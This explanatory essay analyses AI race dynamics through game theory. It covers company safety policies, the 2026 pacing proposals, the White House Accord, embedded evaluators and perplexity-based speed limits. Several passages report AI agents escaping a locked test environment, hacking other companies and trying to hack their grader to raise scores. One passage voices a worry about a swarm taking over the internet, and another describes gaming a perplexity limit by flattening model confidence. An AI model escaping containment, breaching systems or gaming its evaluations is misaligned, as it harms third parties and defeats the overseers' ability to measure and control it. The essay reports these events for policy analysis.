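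The researchers also tried adding a sentence or two about an institution that might help. In tests on six models, a trusted mediator who privately recommended an action to each side raised the share of best joint outcomes from 62% to 93%. Some of this gain may be obedience, since developers train models to follow instructions. Binding contracts added only 3 points overall, and they backfired in the game of chicken. Models that read that the other side would swerve often drove straight on, and crashes rose from 6% to 38%. Non-binding messages raised crashes to 26%. Game theory partly predicts this, since the best response to a rival that is sure to give way is to keep going. If the real game is chicken, a developer that announces unconditional restraint also risks encouraging its rival to keep racing.

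The mediators and contracts existed only in these sentences, so the results show how models react to descriptions of them, and we can't infer whether companies would obey real ones. The benchmark also can't show how common each game is among real AI risks, because GPT-5.1 wrote the scenarios to fit the games.

### Experts in the role of leaders

Before researchers ran these experiments, they used role-play to study how an AI race might unfold. *Intelligence Rising* is a tabletop exercise that grew out of sessions at Oxford and Cambridge in 2017. Teams play the American and Chinese governments and large technology companies such as Microsoft and Tencent. On each turn they choose policies and divide their research effort, and they can keep either secret. A facilitator decides what happens, sometimes by rolling dice.

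*Strategic Insights from Simulation Gaming of AI Race Dynamics* (Gruetzemacher, Avin and colleagues, 2024) draws lessons from 43 games played between 2020 and 2024. At least 39 included some players who worked in AI development or governance, were training to, or otherwise knew the field well. Companies nearly always raced when research was public, and often stressed safety to governments while neglecting it themselves. In quite a few games, the losing side attacked to stop the leader from finishing.

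Teams rarely agreed to slow down or to develop advanced AI jointly. When they did, the facilitator could secretly ask each team whether it would comply, and usually at least one would not. In almost every game, facilitators asked the leading team whether it wanted to delay deploying its most advanced AI, and no team delayed because of imminent safety concerns. Games went better when governments built trust early or teams paused before reaching that stage.

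The players knew more about the dangers than most people do, so ignorance doesn't explain why they raced. But someone playing a technology company tries to act as they think such a company would, so the results may reflect experts' beliefs about companies more than how companies actually behave. The same applies to the players who played China, who were mostly European and American.

A workshop game also has a last turn, and players have little to lose by breaking a promise when nobody will play again. Fernández Domingos and Han avoided this problem by hiding when the race would end.

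Gruetzemacher and colleagues acknowledge other weaknesses. The three facilitators designed the game, judged the moves and wrote the paper, and they had filled in reports for only 17 of the 43 games. They had also designed the game so that companies would outpace regulators unless governments acted early, which makes it unsurprising that regulation usually lagged. Because the teams played giant companies, the game largely missed the rise of start-ups such as OpenAI and Anthropic. The game is more useful for identifying possibilities to prepare for, such as an attack by the losing side, than for estimating how likely they are.

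### AI models as strategic advisers

Even if a government never lets an AI model choose its policy, officials can ask one to list their options or predict a rival's next move. *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues, 2026) reports that seven of the nine nuclear-armed states have said humans will control decisions to use nuclear weapons, but that language models may still shape the analysis leaders see. Models could also shape the analysis behind a decision about whether to slow AI development.

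Jensen and colleagues gave eight models 151 scenarios written by international relations experts and asked each question five times. The 25 scenarios about arms control most closely resemble a deal on AI. On these, GLM-4.7 declined to cooperate in 72% of its answers and Gemini 3.1 Pro in 69%, while ERNIE 4.5 chose cooperation in 59% and GPT-5.2 in 56%. Models gave the same answer all five times on only 65% of the arms control questions and 43% of the questions about crisis escalation. An official who asks a model once could therefore get different advice by asking again.

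In *AI Arms and Influence*, Payne (2026) had three models play opposing leaders in a nuclear crisis. Threats more often led the other side to escalate than to comply. The models sometimes reduced the level of violence, but none chose to accommodate its opponent or withdraw. Neither study compared the models with human advisers in the same scenarios, so we can't say whether the models are more hawkish than the people they might assist.

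The results from *GT-HARMBENCH* also suggest that an official who describes the contest with China as a prisoner's dilemma and attaches a table of payoffs pushes many models towards recommending a race, even if the table is wrong. And advice to hold back may work only if the rival gets similar advice. When Cobben and colleagues paired different models, the share of best joint outcomes fell by 6 points on average, and most of the loss fell on the most cooperative models.

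Some of the models' reluctance to cooperate may come from the answers they could choose from. Jensen and colleagues repeated a small sample of the questions, adding "None of the above" and letting the models say what they would recommend instead. On arms control, models chose it in 14 of 24 answers, and all 14 proposed cooperating on certain conditions. The original question had allowed them only to cooperate or refuse, which left out the conditional commitments that rivals would probably need for a slowdown.

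## How AI companies wrote competition into their safety policies

AI companies were making promises about their rivals years before the calls for a joint slowdown began in June 2026. Most of these promises depend on what the rivals do. Each promise is a move in the game because it gives rivals a reason to expect certain behavior from the company. How credible it is depends on whether the company would still want to keep it when the time came.

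### OpenAI's promise to stop competing

In its 2018 Charter, OpenAI said it was concerned that the last stage of AGI development could become "a competitive race without time for adequate safety precautions". If a "value-aligned, safety-conscious project" came close to building AGI first, OpenAI would therefore stop competing with it and start assisting it. OpenAI left the details to case-by-case agreements, but a typical trigger would be "a better-than-even chance of success in the next two years".

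Such a promise could make a race much safer. In the contest model of Armstrong and colleagues, the leader's safety level is its lead over the next team divided by enmity. Suppose enmity is 1, OpenAI is 0.1 behind the leader and a third team is 0.4 behind. While OpenAI is racing, the leader's safety level is only 0.1, and the risk of disaster is 90%. If OpenAI drops out, the safety level rises to 0.4 and the risk falls to 60%, even before OpenAI gives any help. But the leader will slow down only if it believes OpenAI will drop out.

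Whether OpenAI would want to step aside depends on how much it minds losing. Suppose racing on would give it a 30% chance of winning if disaster is avoided, but would raise the risk of disaster from 10% to 40%. If a safe win is worth 1 to OpenAI, a rival's safe win is worth *v*, and a disaster is worth 0, then stepping aside is worth 0.9*v* and racing on is worth 0.6 × (0.3 + 0.7*v*). Stepping aside is better if *v* is above 0.375. The promise covers only "value-aligned" rivals, whose victory OpenAI could accept, and those are the rivals for which it is easiest to keep.

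It also makes the commitment easy to avoid, because OpenAI decides for itself whose values are good enough. Cowen describes the heads of Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI as each distrusting the others with very powerful AI, which suggests that few rivals would qualify. OpenAI would also have to judge how close the rival was without seeing its unreleased models. It could keep competing if it put the rival's chance of success at 45%, but not if it put it at 55%. The Charter sets no penalty for getting this wrong. The two companies would also be negotiating their agreement when the leader least needed help.

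A company also can't assist a rival that doesn't want its help. *Two Anthropics* (Dubach, 2026) reports that when OpenAI's board briefly dismissed chief executive Sam Altman in November 2023, it offered Dario Amodei of Anthropic the top job or a merger of the two companies, and he declined both. The offer came out of a leadership crisis, and nothing suggests that the Charter prompted it.

OpenAI's *Planning for AGI and beyond* (2023) listed the promise among the features of the company's structure that were meant to align its incentives with a good outcome. Another feature, a cap on shareholders' returns, lowered investors' payoff from winning, but the promise only announced what OpenAI intended to do and changed no payoffs.

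The principles that OpenAI published in April 2026 leave out the Charter's promise to step aside, and Euronews (2026) reported that the company would no longer do so. That may overstate the change, because the Charter was still on OpenAI's website in June, with the promise included. In *Our principles*, Altman (2026) instead expects periods when OpenAI will need to work with governments and "other AGI efforts" to solve serious safety problems "before proceeding further". This is closer to a joint pause than to a withdrawal, and it doesn't require OpenAI to decide which competitor deserves to win. But Altman only expects such periods, and he doesn't say what would trigger them. He also promised to be open about when and why the company's principles change, but gave no reason for omitting the promise to step aside.

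Earlier that month he had written on his blog that AGI has a "ring of power" that makes people do crazy things, and that the only solution is to share the technology so that nobody has the ring. In the terms used above, sharing would raise *v* and weaken the motive to race, but a company can call for sharing and still try to be first.

### Five factors that make cooperation likelier

The year after the Charter, three researchers at OpenAI worked out what would make such restraint more likely. In *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development*, Askell, Brundage and Hadfield (2019) say that a company cooperates if it maintains an acceptable level of investment in responsible development, and defects if it doesn't. Cooperating companies can still compete in everything else.

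They name five factors that help, which closely match the conditions Jervis had given for states. Each corresponds to a number in a simple game. Take the stag hunt in which two developers get 3 each if both hold back and 2 each if both race. If only one races, it gets 2.5 and its rival gets 1. A developer should hold back if it is at least 67% confident that its rival will. The table shows how that threshold changes when one payoff changes by half a point.

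| Factor | Meaning | Change in the game | Confidence needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| High trust | Developers expect each other to cooperate | None, but confidence itself is higher | 67% |
| Shared upside | All gain more if all cooperate | Both hold back: 3 becomes 3.5 | 50% |
| Low exposure | A developer loses less if others don't reciprocate | Hold back alone: 1 becomes 1.5 | 50% |
| Low advantage | A developer gains less by exploiting others | Race alone: 2.5 becomes 2 | 50% |
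| Shared downside | All lose more if all defect | Both race: 2 becomes 1.5 | 50% |

In a prisoner's dilemma, only some of the factors can make mutual restraint stable. If a lone racer gets 4, racing is better by 1 whatever the rival does, so no amount of trust is enough. Lower exposure and a worse outcome when both race aren't enough either, because each developer is still tempted to race against a rival that holds back. That temptation disappears only if a lower advantage or a larger shared upside makes the lone racer's payoff smaller than the payoff from mutual restraint.

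Askell and colleagues also ask why drug companies don't race to the bottom on safety, even though they too gain from being early. Their most plausible answer is that regulation, liability and customers make unsafe drugs expensive for their makers. They expect these pressures to be weaker in AI. Customers can't easily tell how safe a model is, and a disaster could harm people who never bought the product or cost more than any company could pay. If AI advanced very quickly, development would also be more like a game played once, with little chance to punish a rival that defected.

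"The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development" acknowledges, against its own premise, that being first may not be worth much, since latecomers can learn from the leader's research and often do better. It also warns that treating companies as driven only by profit can be self-fulfilling. It suggests correcting harmful misconceptions about AI development, working together on shared research problems, opening more development to oversight, and rewarding companies that meet higher standards.

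### What companies promised to do at dangerous capability levels

In September 2023, Anthropic published the first version of its Responsible Scaling Policy, which set out levels of capability and the safeguards each would require. The original wording, as quoted in PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development*, required Anthropic to "temporarily pause training of more powerful models" if its safety procedures couldn't keep up. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) still described the policy as a public commitment not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm without adequate safeguards.

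People disagree about whether this was the unilateral restraint it appears to be. In *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, Holden Karnofsky of Anthropic points out that the company could always revise the policy, and that every version had warned it might drop key commitments if other developers didn't make similar ones. He accepts that readers could easily have thought Anthropic was "binding ourselves to the mast". A LessWrong commenter quotes an earlier description of such commitments, which said developers would delay "if needed". The commenter thought it would be strange if that had excluded, without saying so, cases in which other groups weren't delaying.

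The disagreement matters because, as Schelling argued, a promise is more credible when the person making it gives up the freedom to break it. Anthropic had kept that freedom, so a rival that had read the policy closely had little reason to expect Anthropic to pause alone for long, though employees and the public may have expected it to.

In 2025, OpenAI and Google DeepMind updated their safety frameworks to let their safeguards depend partly on what rivals did. In its April Preparedness Framework, OpenAI reserved the right to adjust its safeguards if another developer released a highly capable system without comparable ones. OpenAI would first have to confirm that this had happened, announce the change and judge that it didn't meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm, and its safeguards would have to stay more protective than the rival's. In its February Frontier Safety Framework,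 Google DeepMind said that its measures would protect society only if all relevant organisations provided similar protection, and that whether it adopted them might depend on whether others did. It set no conditions like OpenAI's.

Anthropic went further in February 2026 with version 3.0 of its safety policy. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* quotes an executive explaining that it made no sense to "make unilateral commitments … if competitors are blazing ahead". The company now separates what it plans to do regardless of its rivals from what it recommends for the whole industry. Its own plans include ambitious security research, logging all critical AI development and publishing regular risk reports. The recommendations are stricter, and Anthropic says it "cannot commit to following them unilaterally". One is that a developer whose AI could dramatically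 speed up research should make a strong argument that even its own chief executive couldn't use the system to cause a catastrophe.

Some readers took this to mean that Anthropic would no longer pause alone. In April, Anthropic clarified that it remained free to pause whenever it saw fit. This freedom doesn't replace the old commitment, because a company is free to pause without any policy.

### When Anthropic still promises to wait

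An appendix to Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) sets out what the company will do in light of its competitors' behaviour. The policy took effect in July and was still current in early December. The appendix's promises to delay apply to "highly capable" models, meaning those that cross a threshold for automating AI research.

| What Anthropic knows about its competitors | What it promises |
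|---|---|
| Clear evidence that none will soon have a highly capable model | To delay until it has a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it no longer has a significant lead |
| Strong evidence that all those with such a model, or close to one, can make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained | To delay until its own safeguards are at least as good as theirs |
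| Neither of these | No promise to delay, though it would "strongly consider" pausing |

If a competitor has a much better safeguard that Anthropic could implement at a similar or lower cost, Anthropic also promises to make a significant effort to match it, but not necessarily to delay for it.

Anthropic's promise to wait while ahead is a version of a strategy in Fudenberg and Koh's model, in which the leader paces until its rival catches up. In the model's middle regime, this can be better for the leader than racing at once, but only if the rival also paces after catching up. So Anthropic has more reason to keep this promise if it expects its rivals to be careful once they catch up. At that point, its promise to match careful competitors would apply.

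That second promise is a conditional commitment, but it is hard to trigger because it requires strong evidence about every relevant competitor. If Anthropic were 90% sure of each of three competitors, and its doubts about them were independent, it would be only 73% sure of all three. One careless or secretive developer is enough to release Anthropic from the promise. OpenAI's 2025 clause reverses the burden of proof, since OpenAI must keep its safeguards until it has confirmed that a competitor lacks them. OpenAI's rule therefore favours caution when nobody knows what the others are doing, whereas Anthropic's leaves the decision open.

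Anthropic restricts how it can use the excuse. If it decides that AI is creating high risk across the industry, and justifies going ahead partly on the grounds that its own systems add little to it, it must publish a comparison with its competitors and explain how this affected the decision. It must also describe what it has done to warn the public and encourage regulation. If the argument plays a major role, both its board and its Long-Term Benefit Trust must approve the report. The Trust elects directors, and its members are meant to be independent. These rules mean the argument takes more work to use and is easier to challenge, but Anthropic still makes the decision.

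Anthropic also defines the threshold and decides whether the company has crossed it. The threshold is met if Anthropic's models could replace all its research staff at a competitive cost, or if the company observes or expects a doubling in the speed of AI progress, with automated research plausibly responsible for much of the increase. Anthropic has revised this definition twice since February. In July it decided that the threshold would not be met if overall progress was steady or slowing, even if AI's help had made progress dramatically faster than it would otherwise have been.

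*Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) reports that on 10 November 2026 Anthropic told investors it had met the threshold, based on what it expected from future models. A document dated the day before said that its newest released model, Claude Mythos 5.2, had not met the threshold, though the assessment was uncertain. Both statements can be true, because the first concerns the company's research and the second concerns a single model. But the promise to wait while ahead also covers a highly capable model that Anthropic "will imminently" develop, so the promise may already apply if competitors are far enough behind. Anthropic said it was still evaluating the implications.

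In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), the outside evaluation group METR agreed that catastrophic risks from the models of mid-July were low, but thought Anthropic might plausibly have crossed the threshold by then. METR had seen private data, and calculated from Anthropic's own figures that progress had sped up by a factor of 1.97. Zinner reports that most of the relevant researchers at both organisations still leaned towards thinking Anthropic had not crossed the threshold. When a measurement is this close to 2, whether a promise applies can depend on the judgment of the company that would have to slow down.

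### Whether the exit clauses make sense

The best argument for these clauses is that a company shouldn't make a large sacrifice that achieves little. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, slowing down alone achieves nothing against an equal rival that will race regardless. In Gan's model, slowing down alone reduces the risk, but a lab that almost stops its capability research gives up nearly all its chance of winning. Anthropic adds that responsible developers who fell behind would lose their ability to do safety research, a loss that neither model includes.

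GovAI also sees honesty as an argument for the 2026 change. If a company wouldn't stop while its rivals went ahead, a policy that suggests it would misleads everyone who relies on it, including governments deciding whether they need to act.

The objection is that when one company weakens its safeguards, the next can use that as an excuse to weaken its own. Suppose two companies each keep strong safeguards as long as the other does. Both can then stay strict or both can be lax, and either way they are following their policies. This is a stag hunt, a game in which suspicion alone can bring about the worse outcome. GovAI worries that other companies will use Anthropic's update to justify weakening their own commitments.

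OpenAI's requirement to stay more protective than the offending rival would slow such a slide but not stop it. If safeguards were rated from 0 to 10 and the least careful developer were at 4, a company following this rule could go down to 5. If that developer then dropped to 2, the company could go down to 3. The rule only keeps the company above its least careful rival, so stopping the slide depends on the separate test of overall risk.

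Timing also counts against Anthropic. The conditionally safe teams in the models of Han and colleagues start out safe and change only after a rival cuts corners. Anthropic changed its policy before the situation it feared had arisen, because it thought that situation was likely enough to prepare for. Although an early change may have been better than an emergency revision in the middle of a race, the old policy already allowed for a revision, so Anthropic could have kept the stronger promise until a rival gave it a reason to change.

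The dispute was still going in October 2026, when the AI safety advocate Nathan Calvin included the loss of unilateral commitments in a list of nine complaints about Anthropic. Amodei defended the change as necessary for flexibility, according to Mowshowitz's summary of his reply in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (2026). Flexibility is useful when circumstances are hard to predict, but it also makes a promise hard for rivals to rely on.

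### The race to the top

Anthropic's founders expected competition to improve safety as well as threaten it. Amodei calls this the "Race to the Top", in which a company shows that a responsible practice is possible and rivals copy it because they would otherwise lose something they want. He explicitly distinguishes this from building safe AI before someone else builds unsafe AI.

Amodei's main example is hiring. Anthropic has recruited thousands of candidates, and many came because of some responsible practice it was known for. Amodei asks them to tell the companies they turned down why they chose Anthropic. After a few do, he writes, those companies almost always become much more interested in the practice. He says customers and the media sometimes have a similar effect. Companies can also adopt safety methods that Anthropic publishes, and its public analyses of risk can help outsiders oversee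 the industry.

In a prisoner's dilemma with payoffs of 4, 3, 2 and 1, this mechanism moves an amount *t* from a careless developer's payoff to a careful one's. If only one developer races, it gets 4 − *t* and the developer that held back gets 1 + *t*. Holding back becomes the dominant strategy once *t* is more than 1. Nobody has to sign an agreement, and the reward can end once everyone has improved, as long as a company that becomes careless again would be punished.

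This works only if employees and customers can see which company is safer and care enough to act on it. Candidates with several offers may know a good deal about the companies' practices, but Askell and colleagues doubted that most customers could judge the safety of a complex model. The mechanism should therefore work best for visible practices that are easy to adopt, such as publishing a risk report. It is unlikely to make rivals accept a long pause, because *t* would have to outweigh the value of getting ahead. Anthropic's promise to match better safeguards fits this pattern, since it doesn't necessarily extend to delaying development.

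Customers can also press companies to loosen their restrictions. Anthropic refused to lift its bans on using Claude for mass domestic surveillance and fully autonomous weapons, and the US Department of Defense responded by designating the company a "supply-chain risk". Anthropic went to court, and a judge granted it a preliminary injunction in March 2026. Criticism from scientists doesn't seem to have deterred investors. *AISN #86* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026) reports that a statement highlighting Anthropic's risk-taking, led by Hendrycks's own organisation, came out the day before the company's stock market launch in November and gathered more than 1,000 signatures. Anthropic still raised over $81 billion, a record. The fundraising is weak evidence about hiring, which may respond more slowly.

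The best evidence for the race to the top is that OpenAI and Google DeepMind have frameworks with a similar structure to Anthropic's. GovAI adds that such frameworks have served as a foundation for laws in California, New York and the European Union. A law can keep a practice in place after the competitive reward for it has faded. But Dubach points out that similar pressure from regulators could have led the companies to similar frameworks without Anthropic's example. He proposes comparing how quickly rivals adopt safety practices with how quickly they match new capabilities. In May 2026 he thought the evidence leaned towards capabilities spreading faster, though he gives no measurements of either. Amodei's hiring story is more direct evidence of influence, but it supports his own strategy, and it shows more interest in a practice rather than adoption of it.

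Amodei lists choices that cost Anthropic money: strict biological safeguards, support for state AI laws when they were politically unpopular, and a refusal to sell to Chinese-owned companies. These choices make it more credible that Anthropic cares about more than profit, but they don't show that its rivals became safer as a result.

He also admits that the race to the top involves a tradeoff. It works better for a company in the lead, which can do more to pull others up, "but being ahead also accelerates the field". He believes that Anthropic has handled this tradeoff imperfectly but that its record supports the strategy, and that having a company like Anthropic can lower the overall risk.

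In Gan's model, adding a third racing lab with its own computing power raises the risk of disaster from 53% to 75%. For its presence to do any good, that lab would have to improve safety across the industry enough to more than offset those 22 percentage points. The increase would be smaller if the lab's researchers and chips would otherwise have gone to its rivals.

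## The 2026 proposals to slow development together

Since June 2026, AI companies and their employees have proposed several ways for developers to slow AI development together. Each proposal is a mechanism, so we can ask whom it binds, what it limits, who checks compliance, and what a violator loses.

### An offer in June and a request in July

In June, the Anthropic Institute, a part of Anthropic that studies the effects of powerful AI, offered to have the company slow or pause development if other developers verifiably did the same. Suppose two developers face the prisoner's dilemma with payoffs of 4, 3, 2 and 1. If both make this offer and can check on each other, both hold back and get 3. If only one makes it, the condition fails, both race, and each gets 2, as they would have without the offer. Apart from the secrets that checks might reveal, making the offer can't hurt a developer and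 may help it.

A company gives up little by offering to slow down if its rivals do too, so the offer reveals little about the company. One that expects its rivals to refuse can make the offer for the publicity. A refusal reveals more, because a developer that won't make even this promise either doubts that anyone can check whether it is kept or would rather race than have everyone slow down.

The offer also depends on which "others" must slow down. If every serious developer must, a single sceptic can keep the offer from taking effect. If only the leaders must, the condition is easier to meet, but a developer outside the deal may catch up.

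A month later, on 21 July, OpenAI disclosed that its AI agents had escaped a locked testing environment and hacked into at least two other companies to score higher on a cybersecurity test. According to Axios, Sam Altman said the breach had forced OpenAI to pause model training, and that developers might have to pace AI to give society time to "harden". The pause is evidence that a company will stop alone when its own system has visibly failed, but weaker evidence that it would stop because of a danger all developers share.

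One week after the disclosure, employees of frontier AI companies published *Pacing the Frontier*, a statement asking the US government to support international work on tools to "deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development" (quoted in MLex, *Frontier US AI employees call for 'pacing' of development*, 2026). *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta* (Nolan, 2026) describes these as tools for slowing development if that ever becomes necessary, and reports that senior executives also signed.

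The statement is non-binding and sets no limits, but it is useful because it addresses an obstacle to the June offer, which can't take effect until developers can verify each other's restraint. Verification may take years to build, so if governments started only after agreeing to slow down, they would have to wait for it before the agreement could work.

A first-day copy of the *Pacing the Frontier* signatory list has 1,134 entries, 267 of them anonymous. Anonymous signatures show that people inside the companies are worried, but rivals can't tell from them whether the signers have any say over how fast their company moves. When Congressman Josh Gottheimer endorsed the statement a week later, it had more than 1,300 signatories. Gottheimer went further than the employees had and called for clear, mandatory rules (*STATEMENT*, Office of Rep. Josh Gottheimer, 2026).

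### Amodei's three steps

In September, Dario Amodei proposed three steps in *We Must Pace the Frontier*. First, each frontier company would admit embedded evaluators. Companies in democratic countries would then agree on common safety standards and on limits to "the rate of unchecked AI progress". Finally, democratic governments would try to coordinate with authoritarian ones. Amodei adds that the steps need not strictly follow this order.

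He gives two reasons for acting now. The first is that AI has been advancing much faster since about the summer, mainly because it increasingly helps to build its successors. The second is that, in his view, the agents in the OpenAI incident could have done catastrophic damage if they had been more capable. He worries that within 6 to 12 months a similar swarm could use a network of hijacked computers to take over the entire internet.

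Amodei says he rejected a pause in 2023 because models were then too weak to deceive people or act coherently in the world, so researchers would have learned little from extra time with them. He compares this to studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. He supports pacing now because today's models do show the behaviour that researchers need to understand, and he believes an extra year or two of alignment work could greatly reduce the risk. His argument supports the assumption on which Gan's case for delay depends, that safety research makes progress with time. It is plausible, but he does not estimate how much the research would achieve.

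Anthropic committed itself only to the first step, admitting evaluators. It did not promise to slow down alone, which would achieve little in Gan's model because rivals keep most of their speed. Starting with evaluators makes sense because admitting them is a much smaller sacrifice than slowing down, and the other steps need someone who can confirm that companies are keeping their promises. However, a company that admits evaluators may still refuse to slow down.

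Several other chief executives who had called for a slowdown were at the White House on 29 September, according to Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard (2026) in *Read the deal*. Mark Zuckerberg and Jensen Huang also attended, though they had publicly disagreed that the industry needed a slowdown. An executive who supports a slowdown in general can still oppose any particular limit.

### What the White House Accord covers

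At that meeting, President Trump signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence with six executives: Sundar Pichai of Google, Amodei of Anthropic, Zuckerberg of Meta, Greg Brockman of OpenAI, Elon Musk of xAI and Huang of Nvidia. "Super intelligence" here is just Trump's preferred name for AI (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026, *AISN #83*).

The companies agreed to four layers of control:

- Internal controls monitor what models can do and whether they behave as intended, during training as well as after release. These cover cybersecurity, biological and chemical threats, and unintended hacking.
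- An internal team makes sure that the controls work and that the company fixes any problems.
- An independent outside auditor or evaluator assesses the controls.
- An independent committee of the board receives reports from everyone involved and oversees the repairs.

The companies will also meet regularly to set safety standards. They wrote that turning the measures into law might eventually make sense, but committed to them regardless (Mascellino, 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*).

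The Accord's wording weakens the outside check. The auditor assesses whether a company's controls are "operating as intended", a phrase quoted in Free Press Journal's *US President Donald Trump, Tech Giants Sign 'Morally Binding' Frontier AI Safety* (2026), but the company decides what they are intended to do. A company whose alarm goes off only when a model does something extreme could pass, as long as the alarm works. The auditor's findings also go to the company's own board, and nothing in the Accord requires the company to publish them, so rivals can't use the audits to decide whether to keep their own conditional promises.

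A violator of the Accord faces no penalty. Trump called it "morally binding" and almost like a constitution, according to CBS News' *Trump and major AI executives sign "morally binding" voluntary controls* (2026). In *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, Basu (2026) sums up the terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves." Londono (2026), writing for the libertarian Cato Institute in *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution*, sees the Accord as a positive step towards self-regulation that leaves other questions about governing frontier AI unanswered.

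### Why the Accord leaves the race intact

Gan applied the three-lab model to the Accord and found that the agreement would not slow the race. Each lab could still choose how much computing power to spend on capability research, so it would gain as much as before by speeding up. Turning the four layers into law would make them binding, but Gan notes that each lab would still choose its own speed.

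The audits could still reduce the risk by improving safety work, although the labs' response would undo part of the gain. Suppose the audits make safety research 50% more productive. If the labs kept spending half their computing power on capability research, the risk of disaster would fall from 75% to 51%. But racing would now be less dangerous, so they would raise that share to 78%, and the risk would fall only to 59%. Across the improvements that Gan tries, this risk compensation, which *Safety Not Guaranteed* warned about, undoes between 26% and 34% of the gain.

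A fall from 75% to 59% would still be a large benefit, so a policy may be useful even if it fails to slow the race. Gan's model also leaves out monitoring. Controls that caught an agent as it left its testing environment could prevent a disaster without slowing any lab. Nobody can enforce the promise companies made in the Accord, so whether it produces such controls depends on how seriously each company takes it.

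### Evaluators inside the companies

Outside evaluators gained more access in the following weeks. Anthropic announced on 15 October, in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), that six METR staff had employee-like access to the company. Anthropic can't veto their reports, but it can require narrow redactions. Its other evaluators have less access and more limited rights to publish.

OpenAI followed in mid-November with *Our first phase of embedded assessments* (2026), which names METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. Each works within an agreed scope and publishes independently, but OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask them to delay publication.

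These limits are reasonable for informing the public about safety, but they matter more if rivals rely on the reports to keep a common pace. A company could treat the capability of its unreleased models as confidential, and a few months' delay could be long enough to make secret cheating worthwhile. A yes-or-no verdict on whether a company is keeping to an agreed limit would give rivals what they need without exposing much confidential information. METR works inside both companies, so it could in principle give each of them such a verdict about the other.

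Anthropic compares its evaluators to the examiners who work inside banks. But bank examiners represent a government that can order a bank to change what it does, while METR can only report what it finds. Evaluators also can't verify a limit on the speed of development until a company has accepted one, and neither Anthropic nor OpenAI had accepted one when it let evaluators in.

### Amodei's case for a law

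In November, Amodei proposed five principles for legislation. Developers would have to assess risks, undergo tests and audits, and admit embedded evaluators. The law would also pace frontier development and set speed limits to prevent full *recursive self-improvement*, in which AI builds better AI, which builds better AI in turn. Such a law would address two of the Accord's weaknesses, because it would limit speed and bind developers whether or not they had signed the Accord.

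Amodei calls his proposal an early outline, and much of its effect would depend on details such as how legislators define the speed limit. He says Anthropic has already taken some voluntary steps that follow the principles and hopes to formalise them. These steps make it harder for Anthropic to oppose the eventual law and let legislators see whether the measures work in practice.

He still considers stopping or pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable", because authoritarian states might build powerful AI first, AI will bring great benefits, and he believes it can be built safely. If Anthropic ever stopped believing that, he writes, "we would stop". Unlike the June offer, this promise doesn't depend on what rivals do, but it depends on a belief that nobody outside the company can check. A leader under competitive pressure also has reasons to keep believing that AI can be made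 safe.

### What a speed limit would measure

On 30 November, Altman and Brockman proposed that AI companies agree on limits to how far AI may surpass human ability, as The Next Web reported in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (2026). A company could exceed each limit only after showing that it had adequate safeguards, and the limits would change over time. Altman and Brockman said they would rather never build superintelligence than surrender human control.

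They suggested using *perplexity* as a yardstick, an idea from OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki. Perplexity measures how well a language model predicts text, and lower is better. The model reads a text piece by piece and gives a probability to every possible next piece. Suppose it gives the three pieces that actually come next probabilities of 1/2, 1/4 and 1/8. The geometric mean of these is 1/4, and the perplexity is the reciprocal, 4. On average, the model's uncertainty is the same as in a choice among four equally likely pieces.

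Perplexity is an attractive measure because evaluators can calculate it on any text with little compute and without judging whether an answer is good. It is also a single number, so a breach of a perplexity limit is easier to recognise than a breach of a limit on "dangerous capabilities".

Jared Kaplan, a co-founder of Anthropic, replied on 4 December in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026). He published Anthropic's perplexity figures and offered to collaborate, but argued that the measure misses much of what makes models capable and is easy to game. He also warned that the measure would push developers to use more *reinforcement learning*, in which a model tries tasks and training strengthens whatever behaviour earns a high score.

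A company under a limit wants its model to look worse on a benchmark than it is, which reverses the usual incentive. It could easily do this by making the model less confident. If the model gives the right word a probability of 0.8 every time, its perplexity is 1.25. If the company flattens the probabilities so that the right word gets 0.5, perplexity rises to 2, although the model still ranks the same word first. Embedded evaluators could catch this by testing the version that the company actually uses.

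Reinforcement learning is a harder problem because it involves no deception. It can make a model much better at programming or research without making it better at predicting ordinary text. In *Multitask Principal–Agent Analyses* (1991), the economists Bengt Holmström and Paul Milgrom studied this difficulty in employment contracts. They showed that strong incentives for the part of a job that an employer can measure draw effort away from the parts it can't. For example, teachers paid by test scores have less reason to encourage curiosity.

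A limit works the same way in reverse. It discourages the measured activity, which makes the unmeasured one more attractive. Suppose a developer has 25 units of computing power to divide between training on text, which perplexity measures, and reinforcement learning, which it doesn't. If the developer uses *a* units for the first and *b* for the second, its capability is 4√*a* + 3√*b*. Without a limit, the best split is 16 and 9, for a capability of 25. If the perplexity limit allows only 9 units for training on text, the developer moves the other 7 to reinforcement learning, and its capability falls only to 24.

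The limit can even increase the danger. If each unit of capability from reinforcement learning is twice as dangerous as one from training on text, total danger rises from 34 to 36. That assumption is plausible, because a model trained to earn a high score may learn to trick whatever assigns the score. Amodei notes that the agents in the OpenAI incident tried to hack the grader evaluating them. But nobody has established how the dangers of the two kinds of training compare.

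A limit on total computing power avoids this particular distortion. If the developer could use only 16 units, it would keep the same proportions and its capability would fall to 20. It would then have a reason to look for methods that get more out of each chip, and this limit would not measure that kind of progress either. Developers could combine several measures and revise them as companies adapt, but each revision would let every company argue for the measure on which its rivals would reach the limit first.

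Kaplan's objections are therefore stronger against using perplexity alone than against having limits. It is also encouraging that two leading rivals were arguing in public about how to measure a limit, and that one of them published its own figures.

### Whether a slowdown is a cartel

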